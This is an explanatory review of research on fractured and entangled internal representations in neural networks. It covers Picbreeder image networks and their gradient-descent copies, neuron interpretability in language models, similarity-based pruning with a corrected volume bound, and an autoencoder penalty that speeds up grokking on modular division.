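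The student clearly failed to recover the teacher's structure, even though its architecture could hold that structure, its training data covered the whole picture, and it fitted those data almost perfectly. Different structures can produce the same picture, and ordinary gradient descent from random initial weights led to a different one from the teacher's. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the butterfly experiment with 50,000 training steps and found the same kind of irregular hidden patterns. Other priors may do better. Their paper proposes a learned penalty on irregular patterns, while *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) varies a network's depth and number of connections.

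### Could a different basis reveal the structure?

The disorder might come from looking at individual units. Like the rotated copying network in the first section, the skull's copy might contain a unified representation along directions that don't line up with its units. A change of basis, which chooses different axes for the hidden layer, would then reveal that representation.

The simplest version of this objection fails for symmetry, because no rotation of a hidden layer could make all the copy's units symmetrical. Each of the copy's units before rotation is a weighted sum of the rotated ones, and a weighted sum of symmetrical pictures is symmetrical, so the unrotated units would have to be symmetrical too, and they are not. A rotation could still concentrate the asymmetry in a few units and leave the others symmetrical, so the copy might be more orderly than it looks.

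Kumar and colleagues looked for a better basis with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Along these directions, the copy looked slightly better organised but still far less orderly than the evolved network. But the directions that best separate a network's jobs need not be the ones with the most variation, and they need not be perpendicular, as Saha and colleagues found in their recurrent network.

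The researchers also ran random-direction sweeps, changing all the weights in a random column of a weight matrix together. This is equivalent to changing a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways that preserved its symmetry, while the copy still showed only meaningless distortions.

These sweeps are good evidence about symmetry, because a random mixture of symmetrical patterns is still symmetrical. They are weaker evidence about whether the copy keeps its features separate, because a random mixture of a direction for the mouth and one for the eyes would change both features even in a perfectly factored network. The basis objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that the copy is fractured, and somewhat more to weaken the claim that it is entangled.

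### Unusual units and selected sweeps

Mixing sines, cosines and Gaussians in a hidden layer is unusual and might itself cause the disorder, so Kumar and colleagues trained networks to copy all three pictures using only the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common function that outputs positive inputs unchanged and zero otherwise. These networks were disorganised too. In the skull network, many hidden units showed a recognisable skull covered in fine, erratic patterns that cancelled out in the output.

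No evolved ReLU network exists for comparison, but a ReLU network could have used a symmetrical solution. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and all later layers could then have used that value for both halves. Gradient descent did not find such a solution, so the unusual functions can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers say they chose the published sweeps to show each network in its best light while remaining typical. They released the complete set, so anyone can check the selection, but readers must still judge by eye whether a change is "meaningful". Sheppard and colleagues mention later work that measures regularity with standard image-analysis tools such as total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A score of this kind would make the contrast easier to test on many more pictures.

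### What the breeders selected for

People chose the teachers as well as the sweeps. Breeders selected each picture's ancestors, and the researchers then picked three notable examples from thousands. The researchers' choice is the smaller problem, because Huizinga, Stanley and Clune found in 2018 that factored representations were common among Picbreeder networks.

The breeders' choices matter more for interpreting the sweeps. In every generation, they chose among pictures from randomly altered networks. If small changes tended to ruin a network's picture, that network would have produced few attractive offspring, and its line would probably have ended. Weight sweeps also make small changes to weights, so they test something very close to what breeding selected for. Gradient descent did not select the copies for tolerance to small weight changes.

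The breeding process also supplied information that the finished picture lacks. The skull's breeders had looked at many variants of its ancestors, and their choices could favour networks that varied in sensible ways. Those choices may have shaped the teacher's structure, and the student had no access to them. They could help explain why the evolved skull has separate controls for features like the mouth, which Kumar and colleagues find surprising because nobody provided a large set of examples in which those features varied.

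The teacher still had an orderly structure that the student failed to recover, but all this makes the cause of the difference harder to identify. Kumar and colleagues mainly credit the order of discovery, since every descendant of a symmetrical ancestor could inherit its symmetry, whereas gradient descent fitted both halves of the skull at once. They also mention that NEAT starts with small networks. However, when Woolley and Stanley used NEAT in 2011 to evolve networks towards fixed Picbreeder pictures, the resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. NEAT alone is therefore probably not enough to produce an orderly structure, although a large network isn't necessarily fractured.

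Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models that can interpret images in place of human users, and one of these models bred a rough skull. They then varied each weight of the skull's network and showed the sweeps that changed the picture most, which leaves less room for choosing attractive examples. The skull changed fairly smoothly and mostly remained a skull, unlike the copy made by gradient descent, but no weight clearly opened the mouth or closed an eye.

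This suggests that breeding without human users can produce robustness to small changes, but that cleanly separated features require more than such breeding. Earle and colleagues caution that their skull differs from the original and that the comparison also compares NEAT with gradient descent on a fixed architecture. The evidence also comes from a single skull.

### From one picture to a language model

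Kumar and colleagues argue that FER harms generalisation, creativity and continual learning (learning new things without losing old ones). A network that draws both halves of a face with one mechanism can produce a new face by changing that mechanism. A network with a separate mechanism for each half has to change both in step, and if either is entangled with other features, those features will probably change too.

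The picture experiments don't measure generalisation or continual learning. Training covered every pixel, so there were no held-out cases on which the evolved network and its copy could differ. To test continual learning, one could train both networks on a second skull and compare how quickly they learn it, but the researchers leave training on several skulls to future work. The sweeps come closest to testing creativity, since they show that small changes to the evolved network produce other plausible skulls.

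Further training, though, would use gradient descent, which changes many weights together in a direction calculated from the new target, rather than one at a time or in random directions. It might easily turn the copy's skull into a different one. Sheppard and colleagues point to evidence that Picbreeder networks are adaptable and suited to continual learning. That supports the argument for networks with this kind of history, but it doesn't show how much fracture harms a large model.

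Kumar and colleagues connect the skull to large models by comparing the evolved network to a human brain and the copy to a language model trained to imitate what the brain produces. They call the analogy imperfect, but it illustrates that an imitation can match the original's output perfectly while differing internally. It is also apt in one respect, because a CPPN's picture corresponds to everything a language model could ever output rather than to one answer.

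The two cases otherwise differ greatly. The copy trained on a single picture of a symmetrical skull. A language model trains on text by millions of people, in which the same regularities recur in countless combinations, and a shared mechanism could fit them more efficiently than separate ones. The researchers ask what would happen if a network had to draw two, eight or trillions of skulls. They suggest that it might eventually switch to a unified representation, or might just accumulate more fracture while reaching a lower error. The single-picture experiment can't show which would happen.

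#### Counting pencils and chickens

Kumar and colleagues' best-known example from language models concerns GPT-3. In three trials of each question, it always correctly counted nine things when given three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but always answered ten when given three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for office supplies and animals, whereas a unified representation would have used the same procedure for both.

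The example is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers note that GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Six answers from a much older model are also little evidence about current ones. The inference is uncertain even for GPT-3, because a single adding procedure would also fail on animals if an earlier step gave it the wrong numbers.

Kumar and colleagues count inconsistent answers as signs of FER, but they note that consistent answers don't show its absence, because the skull's copy has FER and still gives a perfect picture. If so, tests of behaviour can support the hypothesis but never refute it, and settling the question requires looking inside the models.

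They do cite some internal evidence. Researchers trained a model on moves from the board game Othello and found that it kept track of the board, but through a large collection of local rules for particular squares. Another study found that Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough estimate for numbers of about that size. These findings bear on the hypothesis more directly than wrong answers do, because they describe mechanisms that work only in some cases, where a general one would work in all of them. But a mechanism that uses several approximations isn't necessarily redundant, since each may contribute something the others lack.

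### Readable neurons in large models

Kumar and colleagues also cite the difficulty of interpreting large models. Individual neurons often appear to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. They suggest that polysemanticity and superposition are both probably consequences of fractured, entangled circuitry.

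In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread much of the evidence for polysemanticity. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He warns that these figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing.

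According to Cammarata, most of the remaining cases arise because a neuron first detects one concept and then comes to detect related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

He also revisited InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable. He retrained it with modern improvements to the architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Architecture is evidently a strong inductive prior on how readable a network's units are, even when nobody designed it for that purpose.

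Two other papers support parts of this picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn an alternative set of directions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a later Qwen model and used short written descriptions of its neurons to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text, though the paper acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic.

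*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron promoted the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it contributes the same thing to the output in both cases.

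Not everyone accepts that large models are easy to understand. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in small models to 21.5% in large ones, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. With that many neurons involved, the whole computation may remain very hard to follow even if each neuron is readable.

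### Whether this tests for fracture

The neuron studies are much more relevant to entanglement than to fracture. If most neurons have one main function, it is harder to argue that large models routinely mix unrelated concepts within their units. Polysemanticity is also weaker evidence for FER if much of it came from poor tools or from overlooking how related a neuron's functions were. But the findings lend some support to Kumar and colleagues' method of examining a network unit by unit, since neurons seem to be meaningful parts of large models too.

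A network made entirely of readable neurons could still be fractured. Suppose a model had one group of neurons for adding up office supplies and another for adding up animals. An interpreter could describe every neuron correctly, and each would have one function, but the model would represent addition twice. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact. These neurons could be separate parts of one mechanism or redundant copies of it, and a readable label doesn't show which.

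Sheppard and colleagues make a related reply to Cammarata, arguing that interpretability research mostly describes representations without evaluating them, so easier descriptions don't show that the representations are good. This is a fair answer on fracture. But they also acknowledge that a mechanistic understanding of FER and UFR is still undeveloped, so the hypothesis has no agreed measure that could count against it in a large model. An evolved network with the same output provided a standard of comparison for the skull, but language models have no such counterpart.

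Evidence about reuse would bear more directly on the hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This is some evidence against the idea that new learning has to build its own mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the pretrained model had only one mechanism for each function. One could test that with two tasks that need the same operation, such as counting bricks and counting apples, by disabling the neurons responsible for one task and checking whether the model can still do the other.

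## Sparse wiring and depth as the prior

The student that copied the skull could use many connections that its teacher lacked. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (June 2026), Do and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds a solution closer to the evolved one when the network has fewer connections and the right number of layers. They call such solutions compositional, meaning the network builds its picture from separate, reusable parts.

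### Retraining on the evolved wiring

In their first test, Do and colleagues kept the teacher's wiring, which the layered network encodes as weights of zero and one, drew new random values for the other weights and retrained. Gradient descent recovered only part of the evolved organisation, and the recovery was fragile.

Even partial recovery is a little surprising, because if the zeros and ones stay fixed, the training problem is the same as on the raw evolved wiring, where all three of Kumar and colleagues' runs got stuck. Any difference in outcome would then have to come from the scale of the initial weights, the optimiser's settings or luck.

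This test also gives the student the teacher's wiring, which it would not normally have because the teacher's outputs don't include it. Do and colleagues therefore looked for a way to find suitable wiring from the picture alone.

### Pruning by similarity

Pruning removes weights from a trained network, usually those that seem to matter least. Wanda, for example, ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the activity of its input. Such methods are poor at removing fracture, because redundant parts can all matter. If a network draws a butterfly's left and right wings separately, deleting either mechanism ruins the picture, so a method that removes unimportant weights will keep both.

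Do and colleagues' method, similarity-based pruning, looks for duplication instead:

1. Train a fully connected network on the picture.
2. In each layer, find connections whose weights point in nearly the same direction and so supply redundant information. The cut-off is one divided by the number of active units in the layer, or 0.05 for a layer with 20.
3. Merge the redundant inputs into one by removing the surplus connections.
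4. Retrain the remaining weights, then repeat the pruning.

The procedure reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, about 6% of the original. On the skull, the first round left 1,404 weights, and the pruned network's hidden units showed clear symmetry. Wanda and two other standard methods pruned networks to about the same size, but those networks did not show clear symmetry, so which connections remain matters as well as how many.

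Depth mattered just as much. Do and colleagues varied the number of layers by up to three in either direction and found a narrow peak. For the skull, the best depth was 12 layers, and the organisation disappeared completely at 11 and 13.

A 13-layer network could use the 12-layer solution by passing its values unchanged through the extra layer, so training fails to find the better solution even though the network has the capacity for it. The layered version of the evolved skull also has 12 hidden layers, which suggests that the prior works best when its depth matches the teacher's. Do and colleagues offer a heuristic for estimating the depth when only the picture is available. They report that it also came close to the best depth for pictures from outside Picbreeder, but those pictures have no known teacher network, so they can't be used to test whether the student recovered one.

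### The compositional score

To compare the networks, Do and colleagues automated the weight sweep. They perturbed one weight at a time and showed the original and altered pictures to Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small vision-language model. The compositional score is the share of non-zero weights whose perturbation leaves the object recognisable to this model.

| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
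|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery-ticket pruning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wanda | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLM-Pruner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Muon with extra steps | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Evolved networks (apparently) | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The last row apparently belongs to the evolved networks, because Do and colleagues describe their method as the only pruning method to score above zero. They also report that better optimisers gave better scores, which implies the order of the three rows above.

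Adam and Muon are both versions of gradient descent. Muon also adjusts each update to make its directions more nearly perpendicular, and extra steps make this adjustment more exact. Changing the optimiser more than tripled the scores, so wiring and depth alone did not produce the best results. Do and colleagues attribute the gain to Muon's closer fit to the picture, but making the directions more nearly perpendicular could also help to keep features separate. Even the best pruned networks scored less than half as high as the evolved ones.

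The zeros are consistent with Kumar and colleagues' judgement by eye that every weight in the skull's ordinary copy produced meaningless distortions. The higher scores are harder to interpret, partly because the score doesn't measure how similar the student is to its teacher. A student could score well even if it were organised completely differently from the evolved network. Showing recovery would also require matching the units of the two networks.

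Another difficulty is that the score seems to measure robustness more than the separate control of features. The judge's instructions are to decide whether the altered picture shows a "meaningful semantic change", which includes a change in shape or the disappearance of a part. Do and colleagues call the weights that pass "semantic-invariant", so a weight seems to pass only if the answer is "No". The weight that changes the height of the evolved skull's mouth would probably get a "Yes" and count against the network, even though Kumar and colleagues treat that kind of control as some of their best evidence of good structure.

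A weight that does almost nothing also passes. If 80 of a network's 100 weights had no visible effect and the other 20 each destroyed the picture, the score would be 0.80. This could also bias the comparison between pruning methods, because Wanda tends to remove weights with inactive inputs, which would pass easily, while similarity-based pruning does not specifically target them.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) use a stricter test on language models. They delete one weight, measure how the model's predictions change, and have another model write a rule for when the weight matters. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else must recover at most 25%. The rule may not apply to more than half of the text, and it must keep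 working on new passages. In the small language model Pythia-70m, 12.0% of weights passed on the text used to write the rules, but only 0.4% passed reliably on new text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim warn that weights with tiny effects can pass by accident. The compositional score would be more informative if it also left out weights with no measurable effect.

The judge's errors matter less for the zeros than for the other scores. Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026), in *VDiff-Bench*, tested a larger, eight-billion-parameter model from the same family on finding the true difference between two similar images. It chose the right one of four answers 58.0% of the time, and in 24.8% of cases it answered that there was no difference, although every pair had one. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter model from this family also did poorly at matching locations across two images,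 scoring about 44% on one task where guessing would give 25%.

If Do and colleagues' judge had missed changes that often, the standard methods would have scored well above zero. Those methods' perturbed pictures were evidently damaged enough for the judge to detect the changes. Networks with higher scores are more likely to produce subtle changes, which are easier to miss. Human ratings of a sample of the pictures would show how much of the 0.18 to 0.28 comes from missed changes.

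### Sparsity in larger networks

Sparse wiring also seems to help in larger models if it is present during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights at zero. The smallest part of these models that could perform a given task was roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. In two sparse models, 15.0% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights passed Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's strict test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

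Pruning a trained model had no such benefit in Zhang's *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026). Zhang used Wanda to remove 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier, retrained it, and looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce its decisions about each class. The weights became more modular, with a measure of how cleanly they divide into groups rising from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and to 1.03 at 90%. But the sets of units were slightly larger than the original model's, which averaged 15.0% of all units. They also overlapped at least as much between classes.

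Zhang's result is consistent with the zero reported for Wanda in Do and colleagues' table. But similarity-based pruning also starts from a trained network, so the timing of pruning can't be the whole explanation. What the pruning removes probably matters too.

### The volume argument

Do and colleagues also offer a theory of why the right width and depth are so hard to find. It starts from compositional sparsity, the idea that a complicated function can be a chain of simple steps that each take only a few inputs. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, argues that every efficiently computable function has such a form, so a deep, sparsely connected network can approximate it. This argument establishes that a compositional solution exists, but not that training will find it.

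To estimate how likely training is to find one, Do and colleagues consider all the weight settings that fit the target and ask what fraction of their volume is compositional. They call this fraction ρ. If training chose a fitting setting at random, ρ would be the probability of a compositional result. For a network with L hidden layers of W units, and a target made from P basic parts, or primitives, they state that

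ρ(W, L) ≤ W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L−1)))

The factorials count the ways to give each primitive its own unit. The power of W comes from counting the places where redundant copies of the primitives could go. Extra units and layers create more of these places, so fractured solutions should eventually outnumber compositional ones. Do and colleagues conclude that for any fixed depth of at least two layers, ρ tends to 0 as the network gets wider.

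The stated formula doesn't support this for two layers. With two primitives, it reduces to W(W − 1)/W², or 1 − 1/W, which rises towards 1 as W grows. A fraction can never exceed 1, so a bound close to 1 barely constrains it.

The mistake is in the appendix. The proof divides the two counts and correctly gets W^(PL) in the denominator, but a stray factor of W^P enters when the expression is rearranged. Without it, the bound does tend to 0:

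| Width (two primitives, two layers) | Bound as stated | Bound without the stray factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The paper's numerical predictions don't all match one version of the formula. Its values for two and three primitives, 0.047 and 0.0026, match the corrected formula. Its value for four primitives, 0.000017, matches neither the stated formula, which gives 0.0001, nor the corrected one, which gives about 0.00000002.

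Even with the algebra corrected, another claim is unsupported, that at the ideal width and depth ρ approaches 1 and training has practically no alternative to the compositional solution. An upper bound cannot show that a fraction is large. The paper's predictions also contradict the claim, since they give ρ at the ideal point as 0.0026 for three primitives and 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ for ten. The argument that ρ peaks at a particular depth has the same weakness, because it compares upper bounds rather than the fractions themselves.

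In the theory, a network is compositional if each unit has only a few non-zero inputs. A wide, fully connected network meets this definition only if many of its weights are exactly zero, and such settings have no volume, just as a line has no area. Taken literally, the definition makes ρ zero for all these networks. The proof avoids this problem by counting a looser set of solutions. Pruning also avoids it by removing the connections, so the method can work even if the theory is wrong.

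The formula for the best depth, log₂(P + 1) rounded up, assumes that the P primitives combine in pairs, like matches in a knockout tournament. The evolved skull network has 24 distinct hidden patterns, and if each counts as a primitive, the formula gives five layers. The best depth in the experiment was 12, which would require at least 2,048 primitives. The skull's features probably build on one another in a longer sequence than the formula assumes.

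### Volume and training

Do and colleagues tested the theory on a small task with three striped patterns. The input is three numbers, each 0 or 1, that select which patterns to add, and the output is the resulting picture. They trained ten networks for each width and depth and called a network compositional if its first-layer units mostly responded to one pattern each. Compositional networks were most common at a width of six units, as predicted, and were rarer in wider networks. The best depth was less clear, falling between two and four layers.

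This supports the practical claim that extra width makes separation less likely. But it is an easy case, because the input already lists the patterns separately and the network only has to avoid mixing them. A skull network takes pixel coordinates as input, which contain no such list.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that volume determines what training finds. At six units and two layers, the predicted ρ is about 1 in 390. If training chose at random among the fitting solutions, ten runs would have less than a 3% chance of producing any compositional networks, yet such networks were most common in this configuration.

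Two other papers also show that a solution's small share of the volume doesn't settle whether training will reach it, though both measure generalisation rather than internal structure. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied networks that reconstruct a matrix from incomplete measurements, and compared gradient descent with drawing random weights until some fit the data. They proved that as the network gets wider, the random method's predictions on new cases become no better than chance, whereas gradient descent can still generalise well. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks with more training data.

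Do and colleagues recognise this and suggest that training favours compositional solutions for other reasons. One is flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the error only slightly. In the stripe task, compositional solutions were flatter than fractured ones at every size tested. Flatness may be a better explanation than volume, but it also makes the compositional score less independent as evidence, because a flat solution is by definition robust to small weight changes.

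### Several objects and several pictures

The method works best on a single object. When Do and colleagues trained a network on a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, it separated the objects only partially. The result was weaker still for a photograph of a butterfly against a varied background, which the network also reproduced less accurately. They suggest that scenes involve many more factors, such as each object's position and which object is in front, and that a single image may not provide enough information to separate these factors.

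They also trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input of −1, 0 or 1 to select the picture. After the same pruning, the compositional organisation was gone. They attribute this to each picture having its own best depth, so that no single depth suits all three. Training three separate copies of one picture's network inside a larger one would help test this, because all three copies would need the same depth.

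This is a serious limitation for a method meant to recover structure from unfamiliar teachers, most of which do more than one thing. Sheppard and colleagues cite the work but wrote in November 2026 that no general method for encouraging unified representations existed before theirs. The result also bears on Kumar and colleagues' question of what would happen if a network had to draw many skulls, since three pictures were enough to undo the structure that pruning had produced for one. But those pictures were of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, which have little in common apart from rough symmetry. A network drawing many skulls would benefit much more from reusing its parts.

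## A learned penalty that favours regular hidden units

Sheppard and colleagues change the student's training objective rather than pruning its connections. Hidden units in the Picbreeder networks produce simple, regular pictures, which should make them easy to compress. The researchers therefore train a second network to compress and reconstruct the student's activations, and penalise the student for any reconstruction error. They call the second network a unified factored organizer (UFO), after the unified factored representation they want it to encourage.

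The UFO is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers in a narrow middle layer, called the bottleneck, and then rebuilds the input from them. This works only if the inputs follow a common pattern. An autoencoder can compress pictures of a centred circle that differ only in radius to one number each, but it can hardly compress pictures of random noise.

### Training the student and the autoencoder together

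The student minimises a combined loss:

L = L_task + λ(t) × L_aux

L_task is the error in the student's outputs, such as the squared error in colour. L_aux is the autoencoder's mean squared error in reconstructing the student's activations, and λ(t) sets the strength of the penalty at training step t. Each step first updates the student's weights to reduce the combined loss, with the autoencoder fixed, and then updates the autoencoder's weights to improve its reconstructions, with the student fixed. The student can keep an irregular pattern that improves its outputs enough, because the autoencoder adds a penalty rather than acting as a bottleneck inside the student.

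This loss alone would reward a student for shrinking its activations. If the activations and their reconstructions were ten times smaller, the squared error would be a hundred times smaller, and the next layer could compensate with weights ten times larger. Sheppard and colleagues prevent this by rescaling each unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training batch before compressing them. An autoencoder that always output zero would then have an error of 1, so an error of 0.3 means that the autoencoder fails to reproduce 30% of the variance.

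A strong penalty at the beginning of training could stop the student from fitting its targets at all, so λ(t) is zero for an initial period and then rises gradually to its final value.

As a last precaution, Sheppard and colleagues update the autoencoder only on the examples it already reconstructs best, often just the best 10%. If it trained on all the activations, the most irregular ones would cause the largest errors and dominate its updates. It would get better at reconstructing them, and the penalty would then put less pressure on the student to change them. The examples left out of the updates still count towards the student's penalty, so the student has to make their activations more regular. The researchers tested this selective update against two alternatives, but they justify the normalisation and the gradual start mainly by argument.

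### Compressing units or layers

A layer's activations form a table with one row per input and one column per hidden unit. The autoencoder can compress either the columns or the rows.

A column contains one unit's response to every input, which in a CPPN is the unit's whole picture. Sheppard and colleagues call compressing columns intracomponent regularisation. It encourages all the units' pictures to come from one small family. A row contains a whole layer's activations for a single input. Compressing rows, or intercomponent regularisation, encourages the layer to vary in only a few ways from one input to the next.

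Every activation in a CPPN's layer depends on the pixel's two coordinates, so when the autoencoder compresses rows, a bottleneck of two numbers is enough in principle to reconstruct any row, however disorganised the layer is. But a small autoencoder can't learn the complicated function required to turn those two numbers back into a disorganised layer's activations. The penalty therefore depends on how simply the activations are related as well as on how many dimensions they occupy.

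### The butterfly

Sheppard and colleagues tested the penalty by training networks to copy the Picbreeder butterfly. They used the same architecture and training data as in the earlier copying experiments and trained for 50,000 steps.

One student had no penalty, another had a penalty on columns with a bottleneck of two numbers, and a third had a penalty on rows with a bottleneck of four. Both penalties were off for the first 1,000 steps and reached full strength at step 5,000. The column autoencoder also received a label giving each unit's layer and activation function, to help it compress the unit's picture.

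The student without a penalty again had mostly irregular hidden units, though a few captured some of the butterfly's symmetry. Both penalties made symmetrical units more common, and some units showed prominent features of the butterfly. The column penalty produced many redundant units with similar patterns, while the row penalty produced many units that emphasised the butterfly's main shape. Both students trained with a penalty reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the student without one, apparently because the penalties made activations more compressible at the expense of a larger colour error.

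These were examples of successful runs. The quality of the hidden units varied with the random seed, which sets the initial weights, and some runs with an unlucky seed or poorly chosen settings produced a poor image of the butterfly. Sheppard and colleagues give no success rate, so it's hard to say how often a new student would succeed.

### Regular units and the teacher's units

The penalty made the students more regular, like their teacher, but there is little evidence that they recovered the teacher's particular structure. The two penalties led to visibly different arrangements of hidden units, and further runs produced others. These arrangements can't all match the evolved network, so students trained to favour compressible units can still produce the same butterfly with different hidden structures.

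The redundant units could be separate mechanisms for the same feature, which would be a form of fracture. They could equally be one mechanism whose result passes through several layers, as happens in the evolved networks. Pictures of the units aren't enough to tell which is true, but weight sweeps would help, because changing one of several separate mechanisms should affect only part of the butterfly.

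The penalty also does little to keep different features apart. In the two copying networks from the first section, one hidden layer held x1 and x2 separately and the other held rotated mixtures of them. An autoencoder with a bottleneck of two numbers could reconstruct either layer perfectly, whether it compressed rows or columns. The penalty would therefore be zero for both networks and would not steer the student towards the separated one. This means the penalty encourages unification more directly than factoring, the other property in the UFO's name.

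Like the absolute-weight penalty in the first section, this penalty does not depend on the teacher, so it would make the student less like the teacher if the teacher is disorganised.

Another approach could be to penalise irregularity with a fixed formula, such as total variation, the measure mentioned earlier. Kevin Xu applied it to image-drawing networks in a 2026 undergraduate thesis, *Measuring and mitigating fractured entangled representations in neural networks*. Total variation is high for fine, erratic patterns, so it should detect much of the disorder in the ordinary copies.

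But smoothness and symmetry are different properties. Along one row of pixels, a pattern that rises steadily from 0 on the left to 1 on the right has a total variation of 1. A symmetrical pattern that rises from 0 to 1 at the centre and falls back to 0 has a total variation of 2. A penalty on total variation alone would therefore favour the asymmetrical pattern. A learned penalty can in principle capture any regularities the student's units already share, including symmetry, but it is then harder to predict which patterns the penalty will favour.

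### Grokking and division modulo 97

Like the other picture experiments, the butterfly experiment can't show whether regular units help a network generalise. Sheppard and colleagues therefore turned to division modulo 97, where the network has to work out missing answers.

Arithmetic modulo 97 wraps around after 96, as the hours on a clock wrap around after 12. The answer to x / y is the number z from 0 to 96 for which y × z leaves the same remainder as x when divided by 97. For example, 3 / 2 = 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small Transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest.

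The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 50 comes after 49. The task still has a hidden structure. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grokking* that the non-zero numbers modulo a prime are all powers of one number, such as 5 when the prime is 97. Dividing one power of 5 by another subtracts their exponents, so division amounts to turning back a clock with 96 positions. A network can fit the training problems by learning a general rule like this or by memorising 4,656 separate answers, but memorised answers don't help with the other half of the problems.

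Power and colleagues found that networks often memorise their training data first and generalise much later, which they called grokking. In their best-known example, also on division modulo 97, a Transformer answered nearly all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to answer nearly all the unseen problems correctly. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) notes that networks trained on a larger share of the problems generalise without this delay.

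In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training.

A penalty on incompressible activations might shorten the delay because a network that memorises can have an unrelated internal state for each problem, while one that applies a general rule has states that vary in a few shared ways. Sheppard and colleagues also found that the regular patterns seen in a network after it generalises are faintly visible long before its accuracy on unseen problems rises, so the penalty could strengthen them early.

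They applied the penalty either to the hidden units or to the attention weights, which determine how much the Transformer uses each earlier symbol when it predicts the answer. Using either columns or rows for each gave four versions, all with a bottleneck of two numbers. They ran each version with eight random seeds and recorded the first step at which the network answered at least 99% of the unseen problems correctly. They did the same with an autoencoder that learned from all the activations and with one that kept its random initial weights. All these runs also used weight decay. With weight decay alone, the median was 98,000 steps.

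| Autoencoder | Hidden units, columns | Attention, columns | Hidden units, rows | Attention, rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 48,000 | 8,000 | 31,000 | 13,000 |
| Learning from all activations | 79,000 | 38,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| Fixed random weights | 92,000 | More than 150,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

The best version of the penalty needed about a twelfth as many steps to generalise as weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the same version reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of its eight runs had still not generalised after four million steps. All eight runs with neither weight decay nor a penalty generalised. The column penalty on hidden units did much worse without weight decay, with only one of eight runs generalising. Both row versions generalised in every run, with medians of 16,000 steps for attention and 66,000 for hidden units.

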